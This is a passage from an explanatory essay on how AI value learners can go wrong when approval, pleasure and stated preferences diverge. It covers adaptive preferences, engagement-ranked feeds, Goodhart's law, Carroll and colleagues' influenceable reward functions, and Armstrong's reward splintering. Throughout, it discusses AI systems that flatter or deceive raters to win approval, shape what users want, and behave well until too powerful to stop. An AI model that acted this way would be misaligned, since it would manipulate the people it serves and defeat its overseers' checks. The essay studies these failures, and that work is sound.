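A simple model shows why ratings alone can't settle these disputes. Suppose that a person's rating of their life, *r*, is the difference between how well it is going, *h*, and how well they expect it to go, *e*, so that *r* = *h* − *e*. Real ratings are more complicated, but some invented numbers illustrate the problem:

| Person | How life is going (*h*) | Expectation (*e*) | Rating (*r*) |
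|---|---|---|---|
| A widower in poor health | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| A widow in equally poor health | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| A disabled person with a good life | 8 | 7 | +1 |

A clinic that treated the people with the lowest ratings first would see the widower and neglect the widow. If it distrusted contented people, it would also doubt the disabled person. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because any life that exceeds expectations by one point gets the same rating.

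The widow's pleasure and stated preference may not help either. If she really does take pleasure in small mercies and has stopped wanting better health, both agree with her approval. The woman with the thalamic electrode at least asked other people to limit her access to it, and the unwilling addict says that he wants to stop, but the widow gives no such warning. Any disagreement appears only when someone compares her with the widower, offers her more options, or asks her again after her life has changed. Even then, as the colostomy patients show, it can be unclear which answer to believe.

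*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve because they adapt to circumstances. It also warns that an AI system that follows them could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

Preference data for chatbots also comes from a restricted set of options. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that recorded preferences depend partly on which replies the model tends to produce. A rater who chooses between two poor replies has not said that either is good. This isn't an adaptive preference, since the rater may know what a better reply would look like. It could become one if people used a certain kind of chatbot for so long that they stopped expecting anything else.

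*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many of the responses developers collect express no real preference, and calls for ways to measure whether they do. Such checks could identify raters who answer at random or whose answers change with the wording. They would probably miss an adaptive preference, because the widow's answer may be sincere and consistent.

A system that acts on people's ratings can also cause the adaptation. In the model above, it can raise a rating by one point either by improving the person's life or lowering their expectations, and lowering expectations may be much easier. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

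## Which separation a value learner is most likely to meet

Developers already train systems on people's ratings and clicks, so value learners have probably met some of these six separations. Others would need technology that nobody has built. To estimate how likely each one is, it helps to ask whether it already occurs in the data that developers collect, whether pushing the signal upwards makes it more common, whether someone could spot it from the signal alone, and whether the technology for it exists.

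Being hard to spot doesn't make a separation more common, but it does make it more likely that a system will learn the wrong lesson from it. The table ranks the cases from most to least likely, for systems that learn from ratings, choices and conversations:

| Case | Already in the data? | Does optimising push towards it? | Visible in the signal? | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval produced by the system being rated | Yes: people rate a chatbot after it has influenced them | Strongly: flattery and hidden mistakes raise ratings | Rarely: a misled user's thumbs-up looks like any other | Yes: any chatbot can do it |
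| 2. Adaptive preferences | Yes: many people who answer surveys have had few options | Somewhat: lower expectations raise ratings, but they may change slowly | No: the answers can be sincere and consistent | Yes: it takes only a restricted set of options |
| 3. Companion chatbots | Partly: most ratings cover one conversation, not months of use | Strongly: warmth makes a good first impression | Partly: enjoyment fades, but only repeated ratings show it | Yes: millions of people use them |
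| 4. Addictive drugs | Partly: purchases record the choice but not the regret | It depends: sales figures reward addiction, stated wishes usually don't | Not in purchases, but many users say they want to stop | Yes, but few AI systems could supply drugs |
| 5. Brain electrodes | Hardly: the clear cases are a handful of patients | Strongly, if the system controls the current | Sometimes: one patient asked for limits on her access | Only in hospitals and trials |
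| 6. The experience machine | No: there are only answers to thought experiments | Strongly if the signal is pleasure, but not if it is a stated preference | No: people inside sincerely approve | No |

A value learner is most likely to meet produced approval and adaptive preferences, because they need no new technology and are hard to detect. Claude rarely risked seriously misleading someone, but users tended to approve of the conversations in which it did. The widows Sen described seldom complained about their health.

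Adaptive preferences and companion chatbots could easily swap places in this ranking, depending on what the value learner is used for. A company that sells an AI companion is more likely to meet users whose enjoyment fades as their attachment grows, while a system that decides which clinics get money is more likely to meet people who have stopped expecting good health.

### What people ask for and what they reward

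Even ordinary ratings of chatbots differ from what people say they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how much seven qualities of an AI's replies, such as accuracy, safety and creativity, mattered to them. Most then had about six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 scored replies from 21 models.

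The researchers measured twelve features of each reply. They designed seven to match the qualities in the survey, for instance by counting cautionary phrases as a measure of safety. The survey had never mentioned the other five, which included length and formatting. These five explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven did. Among replies to the same message, an increase of one standard deviation in each of these features went with the following change in score:

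| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 points |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Cautionary phrases | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

On average, people who said that a quality mattered more to them gave no detectably greater weight to the feature designed to measure it.

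This doesn't show that people misreport their priorities, because most of the measures were crude. For example, the number of cautionary phrases in a reply was almost unrelated to how safe people thought it was. When Chen and colleagues instead measured each model's qualities by other participants' opinions, people who cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. People may also have had good reason to reward length, since the median reply had only 57 words and they found longer ones more factual and informative.

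But a system trained on these scores could learn to write longer replies whether or not the extra words helped. Asking people about concrete features might reduce the problem, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. But such information did little to help predict which reply a particular person would prefer. A general model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11.

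The study can't show that length caused the higher scores, and the models it covers are now three years old. People may feel differently about length when replies are several pages long.

### Social media feeds

The addictive drugs row would rank higher if it covered everything people use more than they would like. Social media may be an example, because companies rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely people are to reply to, share or linger on them, and treat these actions as revealed preferences.

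Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want the posts that this kind of ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

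Twitter users preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If their opinions followed a bell curve, they would prefer a random tweet from the algorithm to a random recent one about 52% of the time. They liked the algorithm's political tweets less than recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, so they would prefer one of the algorithm's only about 45% of the time. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses for them.

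So time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, but mainly in politics. But when Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets people said they wanted, it was less angry and hostile mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. These users followed accounts whose posts fitted their stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values. The study found that replies were a likely cause of this mismatch. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and replies seemed to strongly influence the algorithm.

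X's former head of product responded that this was no longer true. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said the company had given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If he is right, much of the problem came from misreading one signal and was fairly easy to fix once staff realised many of the replies were angry.

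Changing one weight may not solve the whole problem. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users re-ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, and the new order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. The way companies record preferences may contribute to this mismatch. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a feed as a whole, for instance by its balance of viewpoints, but people click on one post at a time.

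Feeds can also change the people whose clicks they learn from. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm engaged more and moved towards more conservative positions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 participants and no comparable effect from switching the other way.

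One possible explanation is that people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and still see those accounts after they turn it off. This could also explain why earlier experiments found no political effects from switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. The X study concerns political opinions, not contentment with poor options, so it is only indirect evidence about adaptive preferences. But a system that kept learning from these users would learn partly from opinions it had helped to form.

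### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and some are easier to predict than others. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms. The six cases fit them roughly as follows:

| Form | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks whatever else raises the score | Companion chatbots, adaptive preferences |
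| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in unusual situations, where the signal no longer tracks the target | The experience machine |
| Causal | An action changes the signal without changing the target in the usual way | Brain electrodes, addictive drugs |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the signal | Approval produced by the system being rated |

Suppose a chatbot's rating is the sum of its quality and its novelty, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. A chatbot rated 10 points above average will then, on average, be only 5 points above average in quality. The warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested lost most of their early lead in a similar way.

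*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional form is the easiest to correct for, since a developer who knows how noisy a signal is can discount high scores in advance. Discounting works for novelty, because the developer can wait and see how far the ratings fall. It works less well for the widows, because nobody knows how much of their contentment comes from low expectations. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the signal can work well until it suddenly fails.

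Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal form with a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. An electrode similarly makes a person press a button without making their life better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as another example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

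The usual example of the adversarial form is a story from colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Chatbots trained on approval are in a similar position to the breeders, because developers reward them for high ratings rather than for the help those ratings are supposed to measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models it studied too weak to use adversarial strategies, but two years later, chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users were learning to deceive those users.

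The forms often occur together, so several of these assignments are debatable. A drug dealer who profits from cravings adds an adversarial element to addiction. Adaptive preferences also become a causal problem if a system lowers people's expectations rather than just misreading them.

### Implants and virtual worlds in late 2026

Electrodes rank low because few AI systems have any influence over the current, even though more than 100,000 people have received implants for Parkinson's disease (Breindl, 2026, *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows*).

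Implants for depression are still experimental. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), a team at Zhejiang University in China announced in November 2026 that five of six patients had gone into remission with its device. The study had no control group, and the company behind the device plans larger trials for 2027. The device is "closed-loop", meaning it adjusts the stimulation in response to recorded brain activity. This makes it closer than older implants to a value learner with an electrode, because it could keep improving the signal it records after that signal had stopped reflecting how the patient felt.

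Other new devices are less invasive. The US Food and Drug Administration has allowed an implant that sits in the membrane around the brain to be tested in about ten people (Popular Science, *A brain implant to treat depression gets FDA greenlight to start trials*). It has also approved a headset that passes a weak current through the scalp, and about 55,000 people in Europe and Hong Kong had already used it (New Atlas, *First US at-home depression kit on its way after trial shows relief*). Both devices target brain networks that are underactive in depression, not the sites where Heath's patients stimulated themselves.

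The experience machine is much further away. Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, records signals from areas that control movement so that paralysed people can operate a computer, as Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) explains. Nozick's machine would have to write whole experiences into the brain. Neuralink's implant is also still experimental, with just over 30 people in its early studies, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain-computer implant trial* (2026). Virtual-reality headsets can supply convincing sights and sounds, but wearers know where they are and can take the headset off.

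### Why the rarest cases could do the most harm

The ranking is by how often a system will meet each separation, not by how much harm would follow. A powerful optimiser could make a very rare case matter more than all the common ones. For example, suppose a system chooses among a million plans and scores each by how happy people appear. For 999,999 of the plans, the score is accurate and lies between 0 and 10. The remaining plan, fitting everyone with electrodes, scores 100 but is worth −1,000. If the system tries 100 plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, it will choose the electrodes once in 10,000 times, but if it can search all million plans, it will choose them every time.

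In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more generally that optimizing a signal too hard can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the signal and the goal are. Harm is more likely when the gaps have a "long tail", meaning that enormous gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare. That tail is hard to estimate from ordinary data, which contain few extreme situations.

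In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by tiny pictures.

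In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that the training examples would contain real smiles and frowns but no molecular smiley faces, so they would fit a concept of smiling equally well whether or not it included such faces. Even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

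The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that a system achieves its stated goal in a way that its designers never intended. John Danaher summarises his examples for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles. If its designers ruled that out, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. A system told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. (If Berridge and Kringelbach are right about "wanting", that might not even make anyone happy.)

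*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his view that such an intelligent system would know what its designers meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles. Hibbard was probably right that recognition would improve, since current chatbots can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of a smile. But that ability doesn't guarantee that training will reward the right one.

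Bostrom adds that such a system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Danaher thinks this idea has "significant epistemic costs", because if good behaviour could always be a pretence, no test of behaviour could show that a system was safe. He is also unsure how to judge such outlandish possibilities, which may become likely once AI is advanced enough.

The ranking is a reasonable guide to which separation a system will meet first if it only chooses replies or posts. The ranking becomes less reliable as systems gain more ways to act, because they could then create the conditions that the rarer cases require.

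The likeliest separation, in which the machine itself produces the approval, may also be one of the most harmful, because greater power would make it more dangerous. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine could then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

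## What the cases imply about the target, and what a learner could do

Even if a machine never confused a smiley face with a happy person, its designers would still have to specify what it should increase. When approval, pleasure and stated preference diverge, designers have to say what these signals were standing in for, and philosophers have proposed several answers.

### Seven candidates for the target

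Some candidates for the target are just the signals themselves. Hedonists think the target is pleasure. Others might say it is what a person chooses, what they approve of later, or what they said they wanted beforehand.

Other candidates for the target are meant to correct these signals. One is informed preference, which is what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant information and thought clearly. Another, proposed by the philosopher L. W. Sumner, is a person's satisfaction with their own life, as long as that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. A third is an objective list of goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, that are supposed to benefit people whether or not they want them.

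The table shows whether, according to each candidate, the person in each case would be at least as well off with the thing at the top of the column as without it. Italics mark answers that few people would accept. Several of the other answers are guesses, because nobody has asked the people concerned.

| Target | Electrode without limits | Heroin for the unwilling addict | Warm chatbot, not a cold one | Life in the experience machine | Flattering advice, not honest advice | No treatment for the contented widow |
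|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary pleasure | Unclear: arousal mixed with anxiety | *Yes, if it stays pleasant enough* | Slightly, at first | *Yes* | *Yes, if no misery follows* | *Yes, if treatment would feel no better* |
| Actual choice | *Yes* | *Yes* | Unclear | Unknown: nobody has been offered it | *Yes* | *Yes, if she seeks no help* |
| Later approval | Depends when she is asked | No | Yes | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* |
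| Prior stated preference | Probably not | No | Unknown | No, for most people | Probably not | *Yes, if she never asked for more* |
| Informed preference | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown | No for most, yes for some | Probably not | Probably not |
| Informed and autonomous life satisfaction | Probably not | No | Unknown | No | No, if the truth would change their mind | Unclear |
| Objective list | No | No | Depends on whether a chatbot can be a friend | No | No | No |

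Hedonists must say that the machine would make your life go better, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, their best defence is to distrust the intuition that it wouldn't. People get more pleasure from friendship or reading if they don't pursue pleasure directly, so the belief that these things matter in themselves could be useful even if it were false. Like Silverstein's argument, this might explain the belief without showing that it is false.

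If choice were the target, doctors should have given the woman with the thalamic electrode as much current as she would use. In a starker example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boy whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. He would obviously be better off putting the gun down.

A learner that aims for later approval would withhold the drug from an unwilling addict, who regrets each dose, but it would also have reason to flatter people and put them in the experience machine, because both produce approval. A learner that follows the preferences people stated beforehand would keep most of them out of the machine. However, it would also let a healthy person's horror of paralysis overrule what patients with locked-in syndrome say about their own lives.

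Informed preference, Sumner's proposal and objective lists do better in the table, partly because it is harder to tell what they imply. Nobody can observe what a person would want with full information, so people are tempted to fill in whichever answer seems right.

### What people would want if they knew more

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, illustrates the appeal of informed preference with someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. They should eat the pie if getting what you want is good for you, but probably shouldn't if the target is what they would want with the facts vividly in mind. Information also matters for an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what being a cook or a gardener would be like.

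But people don't always benefit from getting what they would want if they were better informed. The philosopher James Griffin remarked that you would do him no favour by giving him caviar now, even if he would love it after educating his palate. Many philosophers therefore ask what the informed Griffin would want for the actual Griffin, and the informed Griffin might well advise against the caviar.

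This adviser has to care about the person he advises. Heathwood notes that the adviser might instead find his ignorant self pathetic and wish him ill. Philosophers could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but the theory would then be circular, because it defines what is good for someone as what the adviser wants for them.

David Sobel raised a more basic problem in 1994. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like, and he may have to live them to learn some of this. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, distinguishes two ways to do this. In the "serial" version, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But a monk's contentment may depend on never having known anything else, and an adviser who remembers years in the city can't experience the monastery as that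 monk does. In the "amnesia" version, he forgets each life before he starts the next. He may then think the monastery better while he is a monk and the city better while he lives there, and it is unclear which judgement should count. Sobel concluded, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

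In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) argues that someone choosing between a religious and a secular life is also choosing between two people they could become, with different loves and hates. She asks how anyone could compare these two people's pleasures and desires, and she doubts that an idealised self's wishes would have any authority over the actual self.

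Murphy observes that these objections target *full* information, so a theory that required less might escape them. Stephen Campbell accepts that the adviser's ranking would be rough, and compares it to ranking flavours of ice cream, which people manage without perfect precision. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to take up the point of view of each life, because he thinks knowing what something is like isn't itself a judgement of its value. Gwern adds that any ethical system can make mistakes if the cases are hard enough, so an adviser who sometimes errs is no worse than the alternatives.

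These replies are strong enough for the heroin case, because an addict who wants to stop usually knows what life was like both before and after he became addicted, so he doesn't need an all-knowing adviser. They help less with the monk, or with someone deciding whether life with a severe disability would be bearable, because the answer depends heavily on how the experience would change the person.

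David Enoch asks why we should idealise people's preferences. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, correcting someone's preferences makes sense if they track something that is good independently of them, but informed-preference theorists usually say that the preferences make it good. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI systems in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Somebody has to decide what counts as "full information", and the preferences don't settle it.

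More information may also fail to remove strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. Those who disagree have to explain what is wrong with her desire without appealing to a good she has missed, since that appeal would abandon the theory.

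Heathwood shows how to explain the pie case without idealising desires. Eating the pie is good in itself for someone who wants it, but bad for them overall because it frustrates many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. This explanation doesn't work for Parfit's drug, because there the satisfied desires outnumber the frustrated ones indefinitely.

### Satisfaction with one's life, and lists of goods

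Sumner wanted a person's own view of their life to determine how well it is going, but only if that view was authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Plant, 2025) explains that satisfaction is informed if the person would still be satisfied after learning more. This excludes someone who is satisfied only because they don't know about a partner's affairs. Satisfaction is autonomous if the person formed it in a normal way, without being manipulated.

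Sumner's conditions deal with the experience machine and with flattery, where people would be less satisfied if they knew the truth. The widow is a harder case, because she may not have been manipulated, and growing up with low expectations is, sadly, a normal way to form a view of one's life. She might fail the information condition if learning about healthier people would make her dissatisfied, as it did the villagers Nussbaum visited. If she remained content after learning about them, the conditions wouldn't clearly give a reason to doubt her.

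Plant thinks the theory has a worse problem, which he calls automaximisation. If your own judgement determines how well your life is going, you can make it go perfectly by judging that it does. Your reason could be that Paris is the capital of France, which is true and which nobody has tricked you into believing. Plant has made this judgement about his own life, as an easy precaution in case the theory is right.

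A defender of the theory can answer that people can't sincerely judge their lives perfect just by deciding to, any more than they can decide to believe that it is raining. But others can change people's standards. Plant points out that if the theory were true, governments could encourage people to rate their present lives highly instead of making them richer. A value learner could likewise encourage people to rate their lives highly instead of improving their circumstances.

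The theory also leaves out anyone who can't judge their life as a whole. A dog in agony has no opinion about how its life is going, so the theory implies that nothing can be bad for it. Plant argues that the theory is the same as Parfit's "global" preference theory, since people judge how their life is going by comparing it with how they want it to go. If he is right, Parfit's theory has the same implication for the dog. Plant still considers life-satisfaction surveys useful, because they are cheap and probably contain information about well-being, whatever well-being turns out to be.

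An objective list avoids automaximisation because thinking you are healthy doesn't make you healthy. It also gives the answer most people want about the widow. Critics usually call such lists elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Nussbaum's list faced the same objection in the case of deaf people who don't want to hear.

Some philosophers therefore combine the theories, so that friendship or knowledge benefits someone only if they also enjoy or want it. That solves the problem for these deaf people, but it makes better health worthless to the widow until she wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two other ways to soften the complaint. The list can include living life in one's own way, and a person can accept even a very elitist list without thinking anyone should impose it. Likewise, a value learner could treat clean water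 as good for the villagers and still have to ask them before digging the well.

### When the option changes the judge

In most of the cases, the option being judged changes the person judging it, and a better theory of well-being may not remove this difficulty. Heroin gives people a craving for heroin, the machine gives them false beliefs about their lives, and flattery makes them trust the flatterer. The widow's low expectations come from the deprivation she is judging.

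*The Desire Machine* isolates the problem by reversing Nozick's thought experiment. Neuroscientists operate on your brain so that you want everything that actually happens, instead of simulating a world that fits your desires. You return to the real world with no false beliefs and no frustrated desires, and gradually stop doing anything. Most people would refuse the operation, although it would satisfy all their desires.

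If you judge a change of desires by the ones you had before, almost every change looks like a mistake. By that standard, a child who wants to be an astronaut should never lose the wish, because an adult without it is less likely to go to space. If you judge by the desires you have afterwards, the best ones are the easiest to satisfy, so you would do best to want whatever already happens.

Requiring new desires to cohere with old ones might rule out the operation, but it would also rule out ordinary adult desires, since nobody's are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five. *The Desire Machine* proposes instead that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when the desire is *fitting*, meaning that its object deserves to be wanted. After the operation you would want every injustice in the world, but on this view satisfying that desire would do you little good. This seems right, but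 it requires someone to say what deserves to be wanted, as an objective list does.

### Three judges and one user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each action leading from one state to another, and a reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. The reward, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to action *a* when it moves the world from *s* to *s*′. The same person can therefore score the same event differently after θ changes.

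In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would score each showing at −100. Once the AI has shown him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and would score every showing at +100. Let doing nothing score 0, and suppose the AI acts three times:

| Whose evaluation counts | Score for three showings | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Nothing |
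| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Makes him a conspiracy theorist |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Makes him a conspiracy theorist |

Developers already choose among these evaluators, often without noticing. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses something like the momentary evaluator, because people click according to how they feel at that moment. Chatbot developers ask people to compare replies after reading them. This resembles using the final evaluator, and it rewards a chatbot for changing the rater's mind by any available means. Developers who learn someone's preferences once and then train a system on them for long conversations are using roughly the initial evaluator.

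The initial evaluator looks safest in Bob's case, but only because he starts out sensible. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him that way and lure him back if he lost interest. In the other cases, this evaluator would keep people off heroin and out of the machine, but it would also go by the contentment the villagers felt before anyone told them about dirty water.

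An AI that goes by a person's earlier preferences can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. He finds he hates it and would score each further day at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

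Limiting how far ahead the AI plans has mixed effects. Under the momentary evaluator, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields a gain only from the third step, so an AI that plans one step ahead would leave him alone. But clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only an AI with a short planning horizon would serve it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious accepts a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It would allow building a well for villagers who hadn't asked for clean water, provided they didn't object before or afterwards. In Bob's case, it would allow the AI only to do nothing. Under this rule, a version of the person that only manipulation could create can also block a plan. A treatment programme for an unwilling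 addict could be rejected because the AI could instead have made him a willing addict, who would have opposed treatment.

We can't tell from the mathematics which version of Bob to trust. If the AI got him to take up exercise, which he dreaded at first and later loved, the scores could be exactly the same, but most people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends whose preferences are changing, and usually do it acceptably without a theory.

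### Keeping several reward functions and measuring their disagreement

If no single evaluator is reliable, a learner can avoid committing itself to one. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong proposes that the system keep every reward function that fits its training data reasonably well. It gives each function *r* a weight

*f*(*r*) = exp(−*d*(*r*, *R*) − *c*(*r*)),

where *d* measures how far *r* departs from the rewards *R* in the labelled data and *c* measures how complicated *r* is. If two functions fit equally well and one is a unit more complicated, it gets about 37% of the other's weight.

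The system then works out how much it would lose by compromising. Let *m*(*r*) be the highest value of *r* that it could expect to achieve if it cared about nothing else. Armstrong's measure of disagreement is

Σ *f*(*r*) *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) *r*).

The left-hand term is the weighted sum of the highest values the system could achieve for each function separately. The right-hand term is the highest value it can achieve for the weighted mixture with a single plan. The difference is 0 if one plan is best for all the functions. It grows as the functions conflict more, and above some threshold the system classifies its reward as splintered.

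Suppose a learner has two candidates, pleasure and stated preference, each with a weight of one half. It can give someone ordinary help, put them in the experience machine, or support them in a hardship they have chosen. Plant describes someone in the last position, a painter who is miserable from poverty and rejection but firmly believes that his life is better than it would be as an accountant. With invented scores, the options look like this:

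| Option | Pleasure | Stated preference | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Experience machine | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Chosen hardship | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |

The best attainable pleasure is 10 and the best attainable preference score is 9, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. Ordinary help has the best average, 6, so the disagreement is 9.5 − 6 = 3.5.

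If the machine instead provides 100 points of pleasure, its average rises to 50. A learner that maximises the average then puts the person in the machine, even though they gave it a preference score of 0. A learner that picks the option with the highest minimum still chooses ordinary help.

The measure of disagreement hardly changes. It becomes (100 + 9) / 2 − 50 = 4.5, and it would stay at 4.5 if the machine provided a million points, because choosing the machine secures all of the pleasure and gives up only half of 9. With a threshold of 5, the learner would never have detected a problem. So the measure shows the average loss from a compromise, which can be small even when the compromise gives up everything available under one candidate.

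These results all depend on how the learner compares units of pleasure with units of preference. If the original pleasure scores were multiplied by ten, as they would be on a 100-point scale instead of a 10-point one, a learner that maximizes the average would choose the machine. A learner that maximizes the minimum would switch from ordinary help, now scored 60 and 6, to the chosen hardship, now scored 20 and 9.

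The learner could rescale each candidate so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The units then no longer matter, and ordinary help has the highest average score, 0.58 against 0.5 for each alternative. But if the machine's pleasure is 100, the 6 points of pleasure from ordinary help are small by comparison. Its average falls to 0.35 and it comes last, even though the help itself hasn't changed.

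The method also can't detect a disagreement that none of its candidates capture. If the widow's pleasure and her stated preference both favour leaving her as she is, the measure is 0. The designers would need to add a candidate such as physical health, which they would think of only if they already suspected the problem. The penalty for complexity may make things worse, since Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the believable account of a person's values is more complicated than the trivial ones.

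### Caution, and asking for advice

Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that a system that detects disagreement should start with an over-cautious rule, such as a smooth minimum, which gives most of the weight to the lowest-scoring candidate and some to the others. The system could develop a less crude rule as it learns more about people.

Ranking options by their lowest score can be too cautious. It kept the person out of the machine, but it also put ordinary help above the hardship that they preferred by 9 to 6. A system that always ranked options this way would steer the painter towards accountancy, and he would have good reason to resent it.

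Sometimes a system can resolve the conflict by finding a more general feature. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker, and has learned from separate examples to enforce the law and to make people happy. When these goals conflict, it could use its programmers' approval as a guide, since they approved of both. That might work well until the system could influence the programmers, when it would have the same problem as a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings.

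A learner can also ask questions, and the most useful ones are about options that well-supported candidates rank very differently. The learner with two candidates would find out much more by asking about the machine or the chosen hardship than by asking about ordinary help. If the person said they would hate to live in the machine however pleasant it was, the learner could give pleasure less weight.

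Asking a person what they want stops working when the learner can predict the answers. Suppose it can ask either "Would you like to feel wonderful for the rest of your life?" or "Would you like to spend the rest of your life in a tank, believing things that aren't true?" Both questions describe the experience machine. If the learner knows that the person will say yes to one and no to the other, it determines its own reward by choosing which one to ask.

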